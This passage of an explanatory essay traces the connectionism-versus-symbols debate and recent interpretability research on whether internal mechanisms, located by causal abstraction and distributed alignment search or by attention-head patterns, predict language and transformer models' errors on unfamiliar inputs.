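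His best example is a small network, built with Riley, that answers questions about an electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. One group of units records whether each quantity has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. Another group represents combinations that physics allows, such as resistance up, current down and voltage unchanged. The connections act as soft constraints, which other constraints can outweigh, and no unit contains Ohm's law (voltage equals current times resistance). A quantity called harmony, H, measures how well the network's overall state satisfies all the constraints together.

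The units behave partly at random, and a parameter called temperature, T, controls how much. If the network has time to settle, the probability of each state is proportional to e^(H/T), where H is the state's harmony. Suppose the network can end up in only two states, a lawful one with harmony 10 and an unlawful one with harmony 9. At a temperature of 1, the odds favour the lawful state by e¹ to 1, which gives it a probability of 73%. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds are e¹⁰ to 1 and the probability is about 99.995%, so lowering the temperature turns a soft preference into almost a strict rule.

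Given a well-posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reaches the right answer, as though someone had written Ohm's law into it. Even its intermediate steps come in roughly the order in which a symbolic program would apply its rules. Smolensky could also say what happens when those ideal conditions fail:

- With too little time, the network is more likely to stop at a wrong answer.
- With too little information, several states have the highest harmony, and it settles into one of them.
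- With contradictory information, it settles into a state that satisfies as many of the circuit laws as possible.

Ohm's law and ordinary logic don't predict this behaviour. Standard logic allows any conclusion from contradictory premises and gives no answer when there are too few premises. So for this network, the lower-level account predicts both where the symbolic law will fail and what the network will do instead. This strongly supports the idea that such predictions are possible, but Riley and Smolensky built the network's knowledge in by hand. Nobody had a comparable analysis of a large network that had learned its own connections.

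Touretzky used a thermostat to defend symbolic descriptions. The rule "if the temperature is below the set point, turn the furnace on; otherwise turn it off" accurately predicts the device's behavior without mentioning atoms, even though the thermostat contains no stored rule. In his commentary, he considered a thermostat that bounces and suggested that Smolensky would have to discard the rule. Smolensky said he would instead write equations for the bouncing and derive the rule from them as an approximation. The equations should also give the rule's limits, including how long the bouncing hides it after the temperature crosses the set point and whether rapid temperature swings would keep it from appearing at all.

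### The case for "mere implementation"

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, held that the mind is a symbol processor and that a connectionist network could at most implement that processor. Their best-known argument starts from systematicity, the observation that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that Mary gave John a drink can also think that John gave Mary one.

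On the symbolic account, this is expected because the mind builds both thoughts from the same parts, and its operations depend on how the parts fit together. Likewise, a rule of inference that takes any statement of the form "P and Q" and returns P works for statements that nobody has met before. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted this with a network that has one node for "A and B" and another for "A". The first node activates the second because training strengthened the connection between them. That connection does not ensure that the network will also infer "C" from "C and D".

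Systematicity, if it holds, is a good candidate for a law-like regularity, because it applies to thoughts that nobody has tested and supports claims about what a person could have thought. But it predicts only which abilities occur together, not which thought someone will have or when their reasoning will go wrong.

Fodor and Pylyshyn explained errors by distinguishing competence, what a person's knowledge allows in principle, from performance, what the person manages with limited memory and attention. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, had pointed out that people can hardly process "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", even though a grammar that lets clauses nest without limit permits it. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed the demands on memory rather than nesting itself, since "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is easy. As evidence that people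 know more than their performance shows, they noted that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. This defence is reasonable and partly testable, but predicting which sentences a listener will fail to understand takes a theory of memory as well as the symbolic rules of a grammar.

Defenders of the symbolic view accepted that the brain's neurons might form a connectionist network. But by Smolensky's own principle, if that network exactly implements a symbol processor, we can ignore the network when predicting thought. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, described the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionists' theory is inadequate if they can't explain systematicity, and isn't an alternative if they explain it by implementing a symbolic system.

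Smolensky thought there was a third possibility. When a lower-level system implements a higher-level one, the higher-level description is guaranteed to be exact. When it merely refines the higher-level one, the higher-level laws hold approximately and under certain conditions, for reasons that the lower level explains. He illustrated this with a suggestion of Pylyshyn's for finding a network's representation of coffee, which was to take the pattern for "cup with coffee" and subtract the pattern for "cup without coffee". The remainder includes features such as "brown liquid with curved sides", which come from the cup. Starting from "can with coffee" or "man with coffee" gives a different remainder. These patterns overlap enough for the network to process them in similar ways, so a single symbol for coffee works as an approximation. They aren't identical, so the approximation can fail. (His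 mathematical scheme for building sentence-like structures out of such patterns, the tensor product representation, was an attempt to get systematic behaviour in this way.)

Louise Antony and Joseph Levine denied that there was any such middle position. They argued that if the parts of a thought help to explain what the network does, the network implements a symbolic theory. Otherwise, they said, the symbolic theory gets only the inputs and outputs right, and its explanation is a fantasy. Getting the outputs right is enough to predict familiar cases. For unfamiliar ones, it helps to know why the theory has worked so far, and Smolensky's overlapping patterns at least suggest that it may fail in contexts that change a pattern a great deal.

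### If the symbols are only approximate, do they exist?

The philosopher Stephen Stich gave a more radical reading in *From connectionism to eliminativism*. He took Smolensky to mean that cognition has exceptionless laws only at the subsymbolic level. If so, Stich argued, symbolic theories are false and mental symbols probably don't exist.

Stich compared symbols to caloric, the invisible fluid that eighteenth-century chemists held responsible for heat. Caloric theory supported a successful research programme and increasingly accurate predictions. Scientists dropped it when the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules, predicted more phenomena more accurately, and they concluded that the fluid didn't exist. Stich admitted that the things a theory describes can still exist after the theory is replaced, since Copernicus didn't show that Ptolemy's planets were unreal. He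 knew of no agreed test for distinguishing the two kinds of case, and called his verdict on symbols a judgment call.

Stich based that verdict on what happens when a belief changes. Suppose someone believes that the hippie touched the debutante and then learns that this is false. A symbolic model adds a negation sign to one stored sentence. Retraining a connectionist network changes weights throughout the network, and generally no identifiable group of units represents the sentence both before and after.

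Smolensky replied that the history of heat supports him instead. Caloric disappeared, but the large-scale laws of thermodynamics survived, and the theory of molecules explained and refined them. This seems the better reading for prediction. A theory can predict well while being wrong about what exists, as caloric theory did for many years. If laws can have exceptions, as those of economics do, symbolic regularities could still count as laws.

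Stich's example does matter for interventions, though. Someone who thinks beliefs are stored as sentences would expect an experimenter to be able to find the negation sign, remove it and restore the old belief without changing anything else. If the change is spread across the whole network, there is no separate negation sign to remove.

### What is the past tense of an unfamiliar verb?

The two camps came closest to a direct test in their dispute over the English past tense. In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland published a network that learned to turn the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense, such as "hug" into "hugged" and "go" into "went". It used one set of connections for all verbs, with no stored rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions. Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism*, defended the traditional view that speakers memorise irregular forms and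 use a rule for the rest.

The network represented a word by features of its sounds taken three at a time, so that each feature also carried some information about order. In a commentary on Smolensky's article, Prince and Pinker applied this encoding to "albal" and "albalbal", two words in the Australian language Oykangand. If # marks the edge of a word, the triples in "albal" are #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. "Albalbal" has the same five, three of them repeated. The network could register that a triple was present but not how often, so it represented the two words identically. The encoding also gave "slit" and "silt" no triples in common, although they sound alike to people.

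They identified several other consequences:

- "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network must give them the same past tense, although English has "rang" and "wrung".
- It could learn to reverse the order of a verb's sounds as easily as to leave them alone, although no known language forms words that way.
- It couldn't learn to repeat a word's last syllable, which some languages require.

Prince and Pinker presented these points as criticism of the network as a theory of people. The points are also successful predictions from an internal description, like those made by reading the code of the two adding programs. Someone who had only records of the network's performance on English verbs would have been unlikely to make them.

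The competing accounts also differ about verbs a speaker has never heard in the past tense. The table applies each account to four cases, the last of which uses a made-up verb.

| Verb | Memorised forms plus a rule | The 1986 network |
|---|---|---|
| "mail" | "mailed" | "membled", its actual output |
| "tour" | "toured" | "toureder", its actual output |
| "high-stick", an ice hockey foul | "high-sticked", because the verb comes from a noun | A pull towards "high-stuck", by analogy with "stick" |
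| "spling" | "splinged" by the rule, or "splung" by analogy with "cling" | A pull towards "splung", possibly blended with "splinged" |

The network combined pieces of competing answers for "mail" and "tour" into forms that no English speaker would use. The rule account again matches what people say for "high-stick". Hockey commentators say "high-sticked" without being taught to. The made-up verb separates the accounts less clearly. Prince and Pinker agreed that similarity of sound affects irregular verbs, so "splung" would fit both accounts.

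On this evidence, the rule account predicts people better than the subsymbolic account does, but it predicts the network less well. Someone who summarised the network's behaviour as "adds '-ed' to regular verbs" would have expected "mailed", while someone who knew how it superimposed competing answers could have expected blends, if not the exact one it produced.

The two camps also disagreed about how children learn the past tense. Young children often say "went" correctly, then switch to "goed" for a while, and later return to "went". Smolensky attributed this to a change in vocabulary. In his account, a young child knows mostly irregular verbs, and the connections that produce "went" work well alongside them. As the child learns many regular verbs, strong new connections favour "-ed", and the child returns to "went" only after more practice. This implies that the share of regular verbs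 rises before the errors begin. Prince and Pinker said that it doesn't, and that children start making the errors when they acquire the "-ed" rule. If they are right about the proportions, this particular explanation fails.

Smolensky replied that Pinker and Prince had judged a whole approach by one early model. A network could avoid confusing "ring" with "wring" if part of each pattern served as a unique label for the verb, and newer learning procedures let networks develop their own features instead of relying on the triples. He thought it was far too early to say whether connectionist models would be adequate. Pinker and Prince later said they had never claimed that networks couldn't, in principle, learn the past tense. They wanted to know which theory was true of people, and thought only evidence about what people learn and how they learn it could settle that.

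In a letter, Prince and Pinker (1988) raised another objection to the defence that a better network could do the job. A pattern associator, a network that maps input patterns to output patterns, makes interesting predictions if its design is fixed. But if connectionists can change the design to fit any data, the general idea of a network explains nothing without the rules that a particular network implements. Smolensky made a similar complaint about unrestricted symbolic programs, which can simulate any network and so rule nothing out. Both complaints seem right, because neither "the mind follows rules" nor "the mind is a network" predicts the past tense of "spling" until someone specifies the rules, or the network's encoding and training examples.

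The argument over verbs lasted for decades. Seidenberg and Plaut later credited the 1986 model with prompting an enormous amount of research on English, other languages and neural networks.

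## Can a known mechanism predict errors on unfamiliar inputs?

Prince and Pinker could work out some of the 1986 network's mistakes because its designers had chosen and published its encoding. Nobody designs the encoding of a large language model, so researchers have to find part of its mechanism before they can use it to predict anything. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts helps to predict errors on altered ones. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The model follows a simple rule on most prompts, and they wanted to know whether they could tell from its internals when it wasn't following the rule.

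### Matching an algorithm to a network

One of their tasks consists of questions such as "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $7." A simple algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, and outputs "yes" if both are true. The results of the two checks are candidate causal variables, which are quantities in the algorithm that researchers can look for inside the network.

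Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model, such as this algorithm, is a faithful simplification of a complicated one, such as a neural network. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define it through interventions. Let τ translate the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. For every input x and every intervention i on the network, the definition requires:

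*τ(network's result on x after i) = algorithm's result on τ(x) after τ(i)*

Besides agreeing on ordinary prompts, the network and the algorithm must respond to changes in the same way, so that changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced the price-tag task and tested four algorithms as descriptions of how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, solves it. One stores the result of the lower-bound check, one stores both checks, one measures the price's distance from the midpoint of the range, and one stores the whole range as a single unit. All four give the right answer to every prompt, so distinguishing them took interventions. Under these, Alpaca's outputs matched the predictions of the two algorithms with stored checks in up to 90% and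 86% of cases, but only 70% and 72% for the other two, where a random choice of directions already gives about 60%.

### How distributed alignment search finds a variable

The test is activation patching, which copies activations from a "source" prompt into a "base" prompt. It is hard to know which part of the activations to copy, because a variable may not have its own neurons.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has two neurons:

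*h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂*

*h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂*

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. Suppose h₁ stores the first input. Then copying h₁ from a source run on (1, 1) into a base run on (0, 1) should have the same effect as changing the base's first input to 1, and the network should output "true". But h₁ is 0.60 in the source run and h₂ is 0.94 in the base run, so the total is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

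The guess fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair of neurons by 20 degrees undoes the mixing, and the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a total of 1.88 and the output "true". The network does represent the variable, but in a direction that combines the two neurons.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions by training:

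1. Researchers propose an algorithm and choose a variable, a layer and a token position to search.
2. They pair up prompts and use the algorithm to work out what the base prompt's answer would be with the source's value of the variable. For example, the base might ask whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10, and the source whether a $12 item costs between $8 and $15. With the source's lower-bound check, the base's answer should change from "no" to "yes".
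3. They replace one part of the base's activations, using the formula *r_new = r_base + QᵀQ(r_source − r_base)*. The rows of Q are the directions that hold the variable, and everything outside those directions stays as it was.
4. They adjust Q, but not the network's weights, to make the network's answers match the algorithm's.
5. They measure how often the answers match on new pairs. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

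Huang and colleagues used 10,000 training pairs drawn from 1,024 prompts that Llama had answered correctly. They located the lower-bound check in layers 8 to 10 and the upper-bound check in layers 11 and 12, at the token for the whole-dollar part of the price. If the price fails the lower-bound check, the model may answer "no" without checking the upper bound.

A search this flexible could find a pattern that means little. When Wu and colleagues applied their version of DAS to an untrained network with random weights, accuracy reached 69%, about what always guessing the most common answer would give. That accuracy fell to 0% when they changed the prompts. The pattern in Alpaca still reached 95% accuracy on a price range outside the search. Even a perfect score can mislead. In one of the networks that Geiger and colleagues studied, a set of directions passed every swap test for the relation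 between two words, such as "dog" entailing "mammal", but those directions encoded the identities of the two words instead of the relation. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that a swap can change the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

### Turning a variable into a prediction

Huang and colleagues used the located variables in two ways. The more successful one, counterfactual simulation, moves a value from the new prompt into other prompts and tests whether it works normally there. Suppose Llama answers "yes" to a prompt with an unfamiliar currency symbol, "Does the following item cost between £5 and £10? Item: £7." The steps below are a simplified version of the procedure.

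1. Save the activations that hold the lower-bound check. If the model reached "yes" by the algorithm, this check must be true.
2. Take a dollar prompt that the model has already answered correctly and that fails only the lower-bound check, such as a $3 item in a range from $5 to $10.
3. Copy the saved value into the run on the dollar prompt. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change from "no" to "yes".
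4. Repeat this with other dollar prompts, then do the same for the upper-bound check.
5. Use the share of runs that give the predicted answer as the score. If 18 of 20 do, the score is 0.9.

A high score suggests that the model used its normal mechanism, so the answer is probably right. But the model could also get a check wrong and store that result clearly enough to pass the test. This seems plausible because Wu and colleagues found that swaps matched the two-check algorithm up to 71% of the time on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, compared with 88% on prompts it got right.

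Value probing requires less computation because it needs no extra runs with copied activations. Huang and colleagues train a simple linear classifier to read "true" or "false" from the directions that hold the result of a check. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier assigns to the more likely value. A score of 0.98 means the model has stored a clear value, and 0.55 means the value is borderline.

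They compared these methods with two standard ones, confidence scores and correctness probes. A confidence score is the probability the model gave to the tokens it produced. A correctness probe is a linear classifier trained on examples of right and wrong answers, usually using activations at the last token of the prompt. Unlike correctness probes, counterfactual simulation and value probing need no examples of wrong answers.

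The measure of success is AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each possible threshold, this curve plots the share of right answers that score above it against the share of wrong answers that do. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right–wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

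### Five tasks and ten changes

Huang and colleagues changed each of five tasks in two ways that left the correct procedure the same:

- **Price tag:** they changed the currency symbol or added typos.
- **Indirect object identification:** they used Chinese names or turned the sentence into a question about a story. This is the task behind the GPT-2 small circuit, here with a different model.
- **Cities:** the model names a city's country after seeing examples. They changed the language of the template or took all the examples from one country.
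- **Multiple choice:** the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They relabelled the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, or added a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A".
- **Harry Potter:** the instructions tell the model to act as if it doesn't know the books, and a user asks which book a passage comes from. They lengthened the passage or reworded the question.

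The researchers chose changes that made the model less accurate. Rewording the name task reduced accuracy the most, from 98% to 71%. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changes and improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table shows seven of the results, and each row includes the best of four kinds of confidence score.

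| Change | Confidence score | Probe at last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price tag: new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: template in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: all examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice: misleading fifth option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
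| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The price-tag result shows most clearly that comparing methods only on familiar prompts can lead to choosing the wrong one. On ordinary dollar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the currency symbol changed, the probe did only slightly better than guessing, while counterfactual simulation's score fell by about 0.05.

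In the city task, examples from Vietnam barely affected the model's accuracy, but examples from Suriname reduced it from 90% to 72%. One standard confidence score fell from 0.903 for Vietnam to 0.693 for Suriname, while counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947 for all seven countries tested.

Part of the gain comes from the choice of activations. When Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the activations that hold the causal variable, its average AUC-ROC over the six changes to the price-tag, name and city tasks rose from 0.70 to 0.81. In the other two tasks, the variable is at the last prompt token anyway, and the two probes perform almost identically.

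These scores don't guarantee a reliable alarm, because errors are rarer in practice than in the balanced test sets. With the new currency symbol, about 9% of Llama's answers are wrong. If an alarm flagged 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, only about 28% of the flagged answers would be wrong.

### What does the method predict?

Counterfactual simulation predicts whether a model's answer is right, but not what the answer will be. The researchers first have to run the model on the new prompt and record its activations, and the basic version of the score also uses the model's answer. They can therefore flag a bad answer before anyone acts on it, but they can't use the method to predict, before running Llama, that it will do poorly with a new currency symbol. That would require an account of why the symbol disrupts the checks.

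In the price-tag and name tasks, the algorithm that the researchers use to find the variables already gives the right answer, so they could catch every mistake much more easily by comparing that answer with the model's. The results on these tasks are good evidence that the located variables matter, but nobody needs the method to detect errors there.

The method would be more useful where no algorithm supplies the answer, but the evidence there is mixed. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, confidence scored 0.810 and counterfactual simulation 0.785. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower score to how little anyone knows about the mechanism, since questions on algebra and international law share only their format. They also say that tasks relying on memory favour confidence scores. Their results on cities don't fit this claim well, because naming a city's country relies on memory and counterfactual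 simulation did better. Perhaps it matters more whether the prompts share a well-understood step than whether the answer comes from memory.

Someone also has to propose the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies DAS as a "what-then-where" method, which starts with a candidate algorithm and then looks for it in the network. If the search fails, the algorithm may be wrong, or the network may store the variable in a form the search can't detect, such as a curved surface instead of a set of straight directions. Even when the search succeeds, an untried algorithm might fit as well. Huang and colleagues hope that automated tools will propose algorithms, and they point out that a partial algorithm can be enough.

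### A circuit, or a symbolic model with an address?

The variables used for prediction are less than full circuits. For the name task in Llama, Huang and colleagues used a single variable, the position of the repeated name, which they located in layers 9 to 12. They had a symbolic algorithm and the location of one of its variables, and didn't need to know which heads write or read that variable's value.

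The researchers needed the algorithm to train the search. With the algorithm but not the address, they would have known the right answer but nothing about how the model reached its own. The method falls between a concept-level account and a circuit-level one because it tests what a representation does without tracing the components that compute it.

The result also bears on the dispute between Smolensky and the defenders of symbols. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. DAS matched the network to a symbolic algorithm in 100% of swaps, and they concluded that the network and the algorithm differ only in implementation. Llama gets some prices wrong, so it can't implement the price-tag algorithm that exactly, and we can think of the score as measuring how well the symbolic description holds for a particular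 prompt. Smolensky wanted a lower-level theory that would derive the limits of the symbolic one, but counterfactual simulation only detects that a limit has been passed.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that swap tests establish a regularity across pairs of inputs but do not justify claims about what would have happened in an individual case. A high score on one prompt is therefore best treated as statistical evidence about that prompt.

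### Later tests on code and images

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied both methods to programming. Two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged whether their own programs were correct. The researchers used DAS to locate the variable behind each "yes" or "no" verdict, then tried to predict which verdicts were right.

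For Qwen3-Coder, the causal methods kept their advantage on new programming languages. When Campos and colleagues trained on one of Python, C++ and Java and tested on another, the ordinary probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while value probing and counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.728. Value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 ± 0.021. For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly ahead. The advantage also did not hold reliably across kinds of task. When they trained on competition problems and tested on practical programming, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

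They also checked which part of the method was responsible. For Qwen3-Coder, the directions DAS learned scored between 0.70 and 0.75 in new languages, while random sets of directions of the same size scored between 0.48 and 0.61. Value probing did equally well without copying values into other runs. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, counterfactual simulation usually did much better than value probing.

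How strongly a variable controls the output turned out to be a poor guide to how well it predicts errors. In some layers of gpt-oss, swaps changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time, but the same directions predicted errors no better than random ones. Huang and colleagues had noticed a milder version of this in Llama's earlier layers. They suggested that the model computes some values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, so those values can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A feature can also generalise without driving the right answer. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a direction that identifies falsehoods across many domains, but steering the model with it made answers slightly worse.

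Campos and colleagues also found that the methods mainly detected hard problems. For Qwen3-Coder, the trained methods scored only about 0.62 at separating right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem in a new language. The causal methods had no advantage over the best alternative at predicting whether the program itself was correct. Overall, the results are a partial replication, with a modest gain for one of the two models.

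Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, came closer to using whole circuits, though they asked a different question. They wanted to predict which of 48 image classifiers would perform best on a new style of picture. For each class of object, they extracted the circuit, meaning the neurons and connections that produce the classification, and compared these circuits across styles. Their score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes.

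On a standard set of pictures in four styles, the classifiers' ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by accuracy on new styles, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best of three measures that compare activations instead of circuits reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues argue that activations can look the same even when a network has computed them by different routes, and that the routes matter when the style changes. Their proof that the ranking becomes reliable with enough samples assumes that more accurate classifiers also have higher circuit scores, which they support with data but don't prove. The connections between components do seem to add information for choosing a network here, but not for predicting which pictures it will get wrong.

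## Can an internal pattern predict behaviour without causing it?

Huang and colleagues found that the features that best predict a model's errors also help cause its outputs. But a pattern could also predict behaviour without causing it, if the same training produces both. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) looked for such patterns in small transformers, using a task where two rules agree on all the training data but disagree on other inputs. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) had reported early results on the same task in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*.

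### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers to label strings of brackets "true" or "false". Two rules fit the training labels:

- **The counting rule:** a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **The nesting rule:** the counts must match and, reading from the left, the closing brackets must never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Where it appears | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
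|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | Training data | True | True |
| `(()(` | Training data | False | False |
| `())(` | Final test only | True | False |

A model can label every training string correctly with either rule. Testing it on more strings of the first two kinds can't show which rule it has learned, because the rules agree on those too.

The models had one, two or three layers, with two or four attention heads in each. Li and colleagues also varied the weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero during training. For each combination of settings, they trained 15 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings.

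They then gave each model 1,000 strings of the third kind and recorded the percentage it labelled false. A score of 0% means pure counting, and 100% means pure nesting. Sixty-six models scored exactly 0%, and 28 scored at least 90%, including three that scored 100%. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the data order moved the score by more than 90 percentage points.

### A rule left over from early training

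Eighteen models followed neither rule. They labelled an unfamiliar string true if it began with `(` and false if it began with `)`, so they scored about 55%. They can't be doing this on familiar strings, because it would mislabel half of the false ones.

Li and colleagues explain this by a vestigial circuit, a part of the network that was useful early in training and that the model later learned to suppress. The suppression works on familiar strings but fails on unfamiliar ones. All 18 models have one layer and no weight decay, and all the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up counting. This fits the idea that weight decay removes parts that no longer help. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase during training.

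The evidence is indirect because nobody has located the circuit. But if the explanation is right, a mechanism with no detectable effect on any familiar inputs can still determine what a model does on unfamiliar ones.

### Attention heads that track nesting

Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule by checking which brackets each head attends to just before the model answers. They computed a depth for each bracket, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In `())(` the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The third bracket breaks the nesting rule because its depth is negative.

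A head tracks violations in a string if some cut-off separates its attention to violations from its attention to all the other brackets. For example, a head tracks the violation in `())(`, which is the third bracket, if it gives the four brackets attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. It would also count if it gave low attention to the third bracket and high attention to the rest. Familiar strings can contain violations too, as `()))` does. Li and colleagues called a head "hierarchical" if it tracked violations in at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other brackets.

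Nearly all the hierarchical heads belong to one of two types:

- **Violation-detecting heads** attend to the violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to the violations if the last bracket is one, and to the other brackets if it isn't.

The test predicts that a model with at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings will follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones, meaning that it will score above 50%. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did so. The test missed about a third of the models that followed the rule, because they had no detectable hierarchical head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) helps to explain this by showing that transformers can solve bracket tasks with many different attention patterns, including ones that look meaningless to someone examining a single component.

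No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, so this test can't distinguish the models that count from the models that use the first symbol.

### English questions

The second experiment used a task from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024). A model reads a statement and turns it into a question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", it should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" The model could get this right with either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary, while the hierarchical rule, which is the correct one in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

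The rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" None of the training questions were formed from statements like this.

Li and colleagues studied 79 models with about 19 million parameters each. The models differed essentially only in their random seeds, and all were perfect on familiar sentences. The pattern was a head in the first three layers that, in at least 80% of familiar sentences, puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary just before the question begins. Fifty-nine models had such a head, and 76% of those mostly followed the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. Of all the models that mostly followed the rule on those sentences, 85% had such a head.

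These percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule, so guessing "hierarchical" every time would be right 67% of the time. Using the heads raises this to only 72%. The association is real but much weaker than the one for brackets.

### What happens when the heads stop working?

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads cause the behaviour by forcing every head in the bracket models to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This ablation removes the attention patterns and leaves everything else in place. A transformer can in principle still apply the nesting rule with even attention.

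The effect of ablation depended on what a model's heads do on unfamiliar strings. Ablation lowered the nesting score of models with violation-detecting heads, as we'd expect if those heads help to apply the rule, but unexpectedly raised the score of models with sign-matching heads. Having either type of head is a good sign that a model follows the nesting rule, even though violation-detecting heads support the rule and sign-matching heads suppress it. Li and colleagues got the same pattern when they ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average.

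This makes some sense given how sign-matching heads work. Every unfamiliar string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so its last bracket has a depth of zero and isn't a violation. A sign-matching head therefore attends to the harmless brackets and away from the violations that should make the model answer "false". Li and colleagues suggest these heads are either by-products of learning the nesting rule or components that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay makes such heads more common.

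The suppressing effect is clear, however, only if we already know what the heads do on unfamiliar strings. A quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings become violation detectors on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which the predictor uses, ablation tended to lower the nesting score for both types.

Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%. The change in a model's accuracy on familiar strings correlated weakly with its change on unfamiliar ones (0.24), perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings changed so little. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would conclude that attention patterns hardly matter to these models, which is false for unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar strings and become unreliable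 elsewhere.

In the question task, disabling the heads changed hierarchical behaviour by less than one percentage point on average, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads predict the rule to some extent, but the ablations gave no evidence that they support or suppress it.

### Do the training settings predict just as well?

The heads might predict the rule only because certain training settings produce both. Depth and weight decay strongly affect which rule a bracket model learns, and anyone who trained the model knows them already. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on models that they had held out:

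- The head rule, which asks whether a model has a hierarchical head.
- Five general attention statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the tokens. None of them refers to nesting.
- The training settings alone, meaning depth, number of heads and weight decay.

The scores below are AUC-ROCs for telling models that follow the nesting or hierarchical rule from models that don't, so guessing gives 0.5.

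| Predictor | Bracket models, familiar settings | Bracket models, new settings | Question models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head rule | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 | Same for all models |

If the predictor has seen other models with the same settings, the settings alone predict the rule better than the heads do, and using them requires no interpretability. When Li and colleagues held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings became almost useless for prediction, while the internal signals still worked reasonably well. The heads also help separate models with identical settings. In every combination with two or three layers and mixed results, the typical model without a hierarchical head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of models with one.

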